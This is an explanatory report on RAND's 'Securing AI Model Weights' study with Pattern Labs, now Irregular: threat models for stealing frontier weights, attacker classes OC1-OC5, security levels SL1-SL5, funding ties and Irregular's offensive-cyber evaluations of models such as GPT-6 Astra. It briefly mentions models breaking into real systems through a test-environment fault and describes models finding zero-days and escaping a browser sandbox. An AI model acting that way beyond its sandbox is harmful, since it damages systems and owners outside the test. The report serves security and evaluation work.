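# RAND and Pattern Labs (now Irregular): their work on AI model security

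## What linked RAND and Pattern Labs

RAND is an American nonprofit that researches public policy. Pattern Labs, now trading as Irregular, is an Israeli company that tests AI systems for security risks. The two are linked by a study of how AI developers can protect their most capable models from theft. An interim version appeared in 2023, and RAND published the final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, on 30 May 2024. Five of its six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, ran Pattern Labs.

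The final report set out five security levels that people still use to judge AI companies. Pattern Labs later tested models for several of those companies, and in 2026 a fault in its test environment let the models break into real systems. A small news site then reported on the firm's backers and its founders' ties with the first author of the RAND study.

### Model weights and the case for guarding them

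A model's weights are the numbers inside it that a computer adjusts during training, as the model works through a huge quantity of data, until its answers improve. Two of the report's authors described them in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "just a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them, which together hold everything the model has learned. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, the file takes up terabytes. Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer at the AI developer Anthropic, said he spent almost half his working week protecting that one file, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

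An AI company's other secrets include its source code, its training data and the architecture of its models (the structure that exists before training begins). RAND's final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), focuses on the weights instead for two reasons.

Stealing the weights of a leading AI model would spare a thief the expense of producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also have to pay for training data, which for GPT-4 was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, and for refinements to the training method. The report estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Four tokens make about three words, so $1,000 would buy about 150 million words of output. (The report also gives the price as $0.0065 per word, which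 must be a slip for per thousand words.) The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

A stolen copy also comes without its developer's controls. Developers normally let customers use a model only through an online interface, where the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, pointed out in an interview that this monitoring doesn't apply once someone runs the model on their own machines (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The refusals that a developer trains into a model don't help much either, since whoever has the copy can remove them with some further training.

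Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, raised the objection that a stolen model will soon be out of date. Sella Nevo partly agreed. A model's age matters if the concern is which country has the best models, he said, though even then a theft might save the thief years. But if someone wants to use the stolen model to do something terrible, the company having a better one a few months later doesn't prevent it. That seems right, but only if the stolen model is dangerous, and Nevo did not think the models of 2023 were. He told VentureBeat that it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, and gave their use in developing biological weapons as an example.

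*Securing AI Model Weights* also focuses on weights because they are easier to defend than architectures or training data. An architecture is a small enough piece of information for an engineer to memorise, and a great many researchers and engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Most people who work with them don't need to read the file, because they can send requests through an interface that returns only the model's answers.

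A calculation by Sella Nevo shows why *Securing AI Model Weights* puts so much emphasis on reducing the number of people with direct access. If 50 employees can read the full weights and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. With five such employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 10 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. A company cannot simply lock the model in an isolated room, because paying customers need to reach it online around the clock.

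RAND limited the scope to theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It excluded tampering with a model and misusing it through its ordinary interface. It also excluded models that developers have already released publicly, since guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

That last exclusion bears on a wider dispute over whether keeping weights secret does much good. Several of the people VentureBeat interviewed or quoted doubted that it does. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" because capable open models were already in circulation and improving quickly. A policy brief by Stanford and Princeton researchers argued that there was little evidence of how much risk open models add to that already posed by closed models and older technologies. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day were not the main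 danger. The dispute is less about theft than about whether the leading closed models can do serious harm that open ones cannot. The RAND report did not try to settle that question. It called the assessment of such risks a nascent field and suggested that developers match the protection to the danger of each model. As evidence that leaks happen, it counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

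### The two organisations and their people

The study came from RAND Global and Emerging Risks, a division that works on threats to civilisation and global security. RAND's *AI Security* (2024), a notice for a public discussion that July, lists Jim Mitre as the division's director. The division included the Meselson Center, which combines policy and technical research on biological threats and emerging technologies. Sella Nevo, a senior information scientist at RAND who had earlier used machine learning to forecast floods, directed the center.

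Pattern Labs was new when the work began. Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, with Lahav as chief executive and Omer Nevo as chief technology officer. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM. Omer Nevo had managed development at Google Research, where his projects included models for detecting wildfires. Between them, the founders had the experience in AI research and security that a study of this kind needed.

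The firm began using the name Irregular publicly in September 2025, when it announced $80 million of investment, as Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025) reported. The firm appears as Pattern Labs in older documents, including OpenAI's system cards (developer reports on a model's tests and safeguards), as Sequoia Capital, one of the lead investors, notes. Calcalist slightly overstated the change when it described the company as emerging from secrecy, because Lahav had spoken to the press as head of Pattern Labs the year before.

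### Who wrote and paid for the reports

The 2023 interim report had five authors: Sella Nevo, Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny, who is RAND's president and chief executive. Matheny was not an author of the final report, but its acknowledgements list him among the people who helped with editing, review and strategic thinking. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley joined as authors. RAND's citations of both reports list Lahav second, after Nevo, but the order of names is weak evidence of who did what.

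A footnote in the final report lists five of its six authors at RAND and Lahav at Pattern Labs. His affiliation at the time of the interim report is unconfirmed. RAND's citation of that paper lists its five authors without employers, and VentureBeat's coverage at the time called Lahav an "AI researcher" without mentioning a company. Pattern Labs dates from the same year as the interim report, so he may have joined the project as the firm's head or as an individual who was just starting it.

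Even for the final report, it is safer to attribute a role to Lahav than to the company. Irregular's web page *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the report as the work of its chief executive "with RAND". RAND published the report, holds the copyright and arranged the peer review by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND. Omer Nevo is not an author and is not named in the acknowledgments, although some of the experts consulted chose to stay anonymous.

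Lahav helped present the research to the press. VentureBeat quoted both him and Sella Nevo on the interim findings. Lahav said that some attack methods were well known in information security, while others might be unique to AI. After the final report came out, the two gave a joint interview to SecurityWeek, which attributed their answers jointly to "the authors". This is consistent with both men having contributed to the content, though it doesn't show how they divided the work.

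No record was found of a contract or payment between RAND and Pattern Labs, of who wrote which part, or of a joint publication after May 2024. RAND did return to the subject, but without Lahav. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors include Sella Nevo and Bradley, covers the know-how behind AI systems, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The 2024 report had set aside something close to this as too hard to protect.

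The final report has only one sentence on funding, which says that gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work and names no donor. RAND commits to disclosing the source of funding for its published research in a research integrity statement printed in the same document, and "supporters" meets that commitment only loosely.

### The alleged funding ties

On 14 September 2026, after the incidents in Irregular's tests became public, the news site Effort published a hostile article, *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals*. On funding, it argues that Irregular belongs to a network of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and that the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz pays for that network. Some of this is accurate.

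Moskovitz's money reaches such causes largely through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation* records a grant of $6.8 million over two years to Pattern Labs, made in February 2024, three months before the final RAND report. Its stated purpose was software and analysis to reduce the security risks of advanced technologies. This was a large sum for a company about a year old. Effort calls Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, the firm's "first investor". But Open Philanthropy calls the money a "grant", and Calcalist's account of the firm's first investment round says Sequoia put in $30 million and does not mention Good Ventures. These records support Effort's claim of early backing, but not its claim that the backing was an investment.

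RAND received money from the same source. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, part of it for a research fund on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records $2.5 million more in April 2024. Matheny, who co-wrote the interim report, could spend the full $18.5 million at his discretion.

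Open Philanthropy supported both organisations while the study was under way, but it is unclear whether any of its money paid for the study. Work on model weights would have suited the research fund well, and Open Philanthropy may be one of the unnamed "RAND supporters", but nothing found connects a particular gift to the report. There is also no evidence that Open Philanthropy brought Lahav and RAND together.

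Effort's claims about personal ties are harder to check. According to the site, Omer Nevo sits on the boards of Effective Altruism Israel and two other nonprofits, Heron and Probably Good. It also reports that he and Sella Nevo founded Probably Good and an educational charity together, and that Lahav received $395,000 to start a course with Sella Nevo. The funder's own *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s effective giving and careers* supports one of these links, referring to "our grant to Probably Good", which gives career advice, mostly to students. We found no independent confirmation of the board seats, the joint founding or the $395,000. Effort's article lists Effective Altruism Israel among the organisations Moskovitz's grantmaker funds, but the caption to its diagram leaves it out.

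If the claims about shared projects are true, the head of a very young company may have become the only outside author of a RAND report because the people involved already knew each other. Those projects would also matter to readers because the report urges AI developers to spend far more on security than they were on course to spend, and Pattern Labs was building a business selling security work to those same developers. RAND disclosed Lahav's employer, which covers the most direct interest, but it did not name the donors or mention earlier projects between the authors, if there were any. No reply to Effort from Irregular, RAND or Open Philanthropy was found.

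## How the five security levels were developed and used

The five security levels rest mostly on expert judgement. The researchers interviewed 32 people, although the conclusion of RAND's report gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other roles. The others were six information security specialists from national security agencies, six prominent experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two experts on insider threats (attacks by people who already have access, such as employees). The researchers used published research, official documents and press reports mainly to find real cases and to put the experts' claims in context.

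### Sorting attacks by the resources behind them

*Securing AI Model Weights* first defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class sets a rough limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
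| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
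| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The OC categories classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few that matter most to them. A company might therefore withstand a state's routine operations but still have its model weights stolen if the theft were a top priority for that state.

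OC3 awkwardly combines threats as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

### Listing and scoring the attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover fairly familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach networks and data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The attacks range from tricking an employee into giving something away to taking over the site with military force.

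Some of the real cases behind the list are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions examples that may surprise even specialists, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

*Securing AI Model Weights* includes an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also includes vectors without such evidence if most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely, as was the case for several of the AI-specific attacks. It includes a few advanced methods used by states because more than one expert testified to real cases that were not public, so readers have to take these on trust. Leaving them out would probably have been worse, since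 many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Next, the experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Taking over a random laptop with no useful permissions did not count. The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which is presumably why military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5.

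The authors collected initial estimates from experts, then showed them provisional scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could argue with one another in person. Some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are not true averages, and the authors call them a "center of mass" of opinion. They ignored a claim if known attacks contradicted it, for example if an expert called a method infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

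Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the authors encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that everyone agreed with it or that few people looked at it closely. The scores also describe the situation in 2024. The authors marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering (manipulating people into helping), password cracking and all five of the AI-specific attacks.

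### From scores to security levels

Each security level is the protection needed against the operational capacity class with the same number. A protective measure's level depended on the lowest class of attacker that scored above 1 for the attack the measure was meant to counter.

In candidate placement, for example, an attacker gets an agent hired by the target company. This scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. OC4 is the lowest class with a score above 1, so measures against candidate placement belong in SL4. Bribery scored 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so measures against it belong in SL3. The published benchmarks fit these results. SL3 calls for a programme to detect insider threats, and SL4 calls for a more advanced one with occasional tests of employees' integrity.

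The last column of the table below comes from applying the same rule to all 38 sets of scores. Each level also includes all the measures from lower levels.

| Level | What the system should do | Examples of added measures | Vectors that first count at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access controls for sensitive assets | 10 |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external security reviews | 5 |
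| SL3 | Likely stop criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that make weights harder to copy, two independent layers of security | 14 |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading state attackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers | 8 |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of the network that stores the weights, eight independent layers | 1 |

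*Securing AI Model Weights* says that eight vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while its scores give nine. The count of eight may leave out military takeover, the only vector that scores above 1 for OC5 alone.

That single vector also means that the scoring rule explains very little of SL5, so the level meant for the most dangerous attackers has the least support from the scores. Nearly everything SL5 adds must have come from the authors' further consultations with experts and from their wish for overlapping defences in case some fail. They acknowledged that their work on the benchmarks was qualitative and not strictly formulaic.

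The cut-off is also a weakness, because the rule treats a score of 1 as infeasible even though that score allows up to a 20 per cent chance of success. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance and ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. *Securing AI Model Weights* acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the rule does not account for this. The scores also assume a victim with only SL1 protection, so they help to show which attacks a company has to worry about, but not how well the recommended measures would stop them.

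### What separates SL3 from SL4

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for judging today's companies, because SL4 is the first level meant to keep out state attackers. At SL3, authorised staff reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying them harder. For SL4, *Securing AI Model Weights* treats software alone as insufficient at the most critical points and calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A frontier model takes up terabytes and its written answers are tiny by comparison, so a strict limit can obstruct a thief without blocking the answers. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a single terabyte would take nearly 12 days.

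SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, and which Pattern Labs later worked on itself. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four. States can have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed, and the extra layers are meant to stop an attacker who uses one to get through another layer.

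SL4 also requires a company to vet its investors and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. "Securing AI Model Weights" predicted that this level would reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3. It described SL5 as impossible in 2024 and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Disagreements among the experts

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the weaker attackers could do. They disagreed about OC4 and OC5, and about physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's timing or radio emissions, were especially contentious. So was direct access to zero-days at scale, where an attacker can draw on a ready supply of unknown flaws. The experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that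 companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it. They also agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

The experts were similarly split over the levels themselves. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these conflicting views, so a company that fully met either benchmark would still have only a rough idea of how secure it was.

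The experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting the rate of output, one of the measures that separate SL4 from SL3. Supporters considered it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work, while critics thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others called this unnecessary or unrealistic.

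Experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of well-run basic security, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its own network, and many stressed it independently. They also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### Did companies shape their own yardstick?

Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked for the companies whose security the levels would later measure, and another four had previously worked for such companies. The acknowledgements name 18 of the experts consulted but not their employers. At least one, Jason Clinton, then led information security at Anthropic.

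It made sense to include these people because they know how staff use the weights and which restrictions would bring work to a halt. Outsiders would have had to guess at much of this. But these people also had an interest in benchmarks that their employers could meet. RAND reports that the most controversial measures in SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, but does not identify who objected to them.

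The final benchmarks include many expensive measures, which is some evidence that the companies did not water the benchmarks down. This evidence is not conclusive, because the published report does not show what the authors dropped or softened. The 12 experts from government and the security industry could also object to attempts to weaken the benchmarks.

*Securing AI Model Weights* describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and does not say which level any company ought to reach. A company gains little from an easy benchmark if the levels are only a planning aid, but it gains more when outsiders use them to grade it, as they now do.

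### How people have used the levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) presented the levels as a companion to the voluntary safety policies that AI companies had begun to publish, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. These policies tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous it is, but according to the report they lacked concrete plans for security. The report described its levels as consistent with the policies and said they could serve as a rough blueprint for the missing plans. This does not show that the companies later adopted RAND's levels.

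RAND used the five security levels again in a 2026 report on algorithmic insights, or know-how. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, defined five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5), and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with the W standing for weights. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. It cannot ignore weights altogether, because a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques used to build it.

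Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, and their results differ most from the 2024 results on human intelligence. In 2024, every human intelligence vector scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. The 2026 participants rated human intelligence threats to know-how as highly feasible for all five classes. An amateur is unlikely to bribe someone into copying terabytes of weights, but may well pick up a useful idea from a conversation or a conference talk. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of anything. At ISL4 and ISL5, this could extend to restricting researchers' travel.

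People outside RAND use the levels to grade companies. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeats the ratings, but Reuters said it could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

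Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. No published RAND assessment with these ratings has been found, so it is unclear which measures the two companies were missing. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider would struggle to find out how many employees can read the weights, or whether two layers of security are independent. The 2024 report called it "challenging and even controversial" to judge which real systems meet the requirements. "Just below" SL3 is also vague, since it could mean that a company lacks one measure or many.

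But Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated state attackers who combine several new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, which fits a rating below SL4. It also excluded sophisticated insiders. This could mean that Anthropic falls short of SL3 as well, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and the definition of OC3 gives a senior member of the research team as an example. However, "sophisticated" might refer only to agents working for a state. Anthropic added that no frontier developer yet met the higher standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

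Press coverage can treat the security levels as requirements, although they are a planning aid. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) calls SL3 the "required" standard, but RAND doesn't require anyone to meet any level. However, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts thanked in the 2024 report, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

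Rosen's view of what better security would require is close to RAND's. According to Mehta, she said the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their work on new models. She also wanted the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

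## The firm's later work for AI developers

For RAND, Lahav and his co-authors worked out how a company can protect its model from attackers. Most of his firm's publications since then are about measuring how well a model can attack other people's systems. The two tasks are connected because a developer must know how dangerous a model is before deciding how much protection the model needs.

### Early tests of hacking skill

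Evaluators first tested models' knowledge of hacking with multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. They then used capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. These tests were harder but often unrealistic, and evaluators have since moved to more complex tasks.

OpenAI cited the firm's evaluations in its 2025 system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, as Irregular (2025) noted in a press release. Irregular tested GPT-5 on its own challenges in evasion (getting past antivirus software and other defences), network exploitation and vulnerability discovery, combining measurements with qualitative judgements. OpenAI released GPT-5 without the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" cyber capability. The first general-purpose model with those safeguards was GPT-5.4 Thinking in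 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

By then the tests had changed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of short tasks that each test one skill, and CyScenarioBench, in which the model has to carry out a multi-stage attack. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the firm added FrontierCyber, which uses ordinary commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* stresses that nobody plants flaws in these products for the model to find.

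### The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular had tested on all three sets. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
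| – Elite (7 challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | 6 solved at least once, 27% average success | 9 solved at least once, 59% average success |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. Since it never failed at the other two kinds of task, both unsolved tasks must have involved evasion, the one skill that barely improved. Each solution cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

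The FrontierCyber results matter most because the flaws were real. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let it run its own code on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It also broke into the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain such an attack. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's tests mentions the browser flaw but not that the sandbox was off.

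OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Irregular's results alone would not have justified the label, because Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The stronger evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who gave Astra source code, standard tools and up to 64 assisting agents, but no advice. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, including an escape from the browser's sandbox. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a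 hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two teams' results may differ only because they chose different targets or gave the model different amounts of time.

### SOLVE and the difficulty of a test

The number of challenges a model solves means little without some idea of how hard they are. Difficulty can be measured by holding a competition and counting the teams that solve each challenge, but competitions are expensive and their results are hard to compare. The firm developed a cheaper method called SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits). Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes it as a framework for making a judgement and says that the score is not objective.

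The evaluator must already know the intended solution. They score four components from 0 to 10: the difficulty of analysing the code, of discovering the flaw and of developing a working attack, and the specialist knowledge required. Each score comes from narrower questions, which for code analysis cover how readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is exposed to attack. A formula combines the four scores into a total that stays close to the highest one, so a challenge with one very hard part counts as hard even if the rest is trivial. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve challenges that score below 4, while challenges that score 9 or more need the best researchers.

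Irregular checked the method against 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian hacking competition. The scores accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge, and about 72 per cent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on logarithmic scales). This is a good result, but the sample was small and the firm chose it. The check also did not test whether what is difficult for people is also difficult for models.

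The firm has since extended the method to whole operations with SOLVE+, which adds scores for reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* works through an example that the US nonprofit MITRE assembled from the known methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In ten steps, the attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious file, decides whether the victim is worth more effort, installs quieter malware, and uses stolen credentials to reach a second computer.

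Reaching the second computer is the hardest step, at 3.4. Collecting and removing data from the first comes next, at 3.0. Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the scores cannot simply be added up. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps, the formula is:

SOLVE+ = planning score ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

For example, two steps of 3.0 would combine to 3.7. In the APT29 case, the ten steps together contribute about 4.6, and the planning score of 4.2, divided by five, contributes 0.84, for a total of 5.4. Every step would count as easy on its own, but the operation as a whole is of medium difficulty. How much planning should count is uncertain, and Irregular calls dividing by five its current best estimate.

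SOLVE cannot score a challenge that depends on finding a new zero-day, because a judge who doesn't know the flaw can't say how hard it is to find. Many FrontierCyber challenges are of this kind, so Irregular groups them by predicted difficulty instead. These predictions seem unreliable, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. The total number of challenges solved and what the model broke into are therefore safer guides than the difficulty labels.

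### Protecting a model while it runs

Pattern Labs' paper with Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), is the firm's work closest to the RAND report. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A company can encrypt the model's weights in storage but must decrypt them to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. A cloud provider or an intruder on its machines might therefore be able to copy the weights while the model runs.

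The proposed solution is to decrypt the model's weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware seals off even from the operating system. The hardware also signs a statement of which program is running there. The program sends this statement to a separate key service, along with a temporary public key. If the statement matches an authorised program, the service sends back the key to the weights, encrypted with the temporary key. The program can then decrypt the weights and run the model. Users can encrypt their requests in a similar way, so that neither the cloud provider nor the developer can read them.

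The security of the design depends heavily on where the key service runs. Using the cloud provider's service is easiest, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but must then build the service securely and protect the connection to it. The service can also run inside the sealed environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but that some existing products make it difficult.

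AI chips add another problem because they are separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own sealed environments. With others, data may travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is "not airtight".

They divide the remaining risks into flaws in the components and mistakes by whoever puts them together. A chip might leak information through a side channel, or an attacker might tamper with a part before it reaches the data centre. A developer might leave a debugging mode available, or forget to withdraw an old program's access to the key after someone finds a flaw in the program. An attacker could then run the old program and use the flaw to steal the weights. Thieves can also take the encrypted file and wait for a way to decrypt it.

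The paper covers only inference, so an insecure backup of the weights would defeat the design. It also leaves out the connections between AI chips, which is a serious gap for frontier models because they usually run on many chips. The paper sets out design principles and does not show that Anthropic was running its own models this way. It repeats RAND's advice that companies aiming for SL5 employ experts to search for zero-days in the components they rely on. Given the FrontierCyber results, a model could plausibly do some of that searching, for defenders or for thieves.

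### Who pays the evaluator

Irregular announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Calcalist reported that the company had raised the money in two rounds a few weeks apart. The financing reportedly valued the company at $450 million, though its press release gave no valuation. The company then had 25 employees and, according to Globes, millions of dollars in annual revenue. In the press release, Irregular also promoted the RAND report as one it had co-authored.

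The founders told Calcalist that revenue was coming from "the largest labs in the world like OpenAI and Anthropic". The UK government was also a client. *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (Globes, 2026) names Google as another user, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Meta.

Few companies develop frontier models, so a firm that tests them depends heavily on keeping each one as a customer. It also needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer decides what to include in the system card. It is less clear whether this would bias the results upward or downward. A low score makes it easier to release a model with few restrictions, but a high score helps the developer advertise what the model can do.

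The Astra evaluation shows no clear sign that Irregular softened its findings. Irregular thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", but said that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. If anything, OpenAI's failure to mention the disabled sandbox made Astra look more dangerous. But one evaluation cannot rule out subtler effects, such as on which tests the two companies agreed to run.

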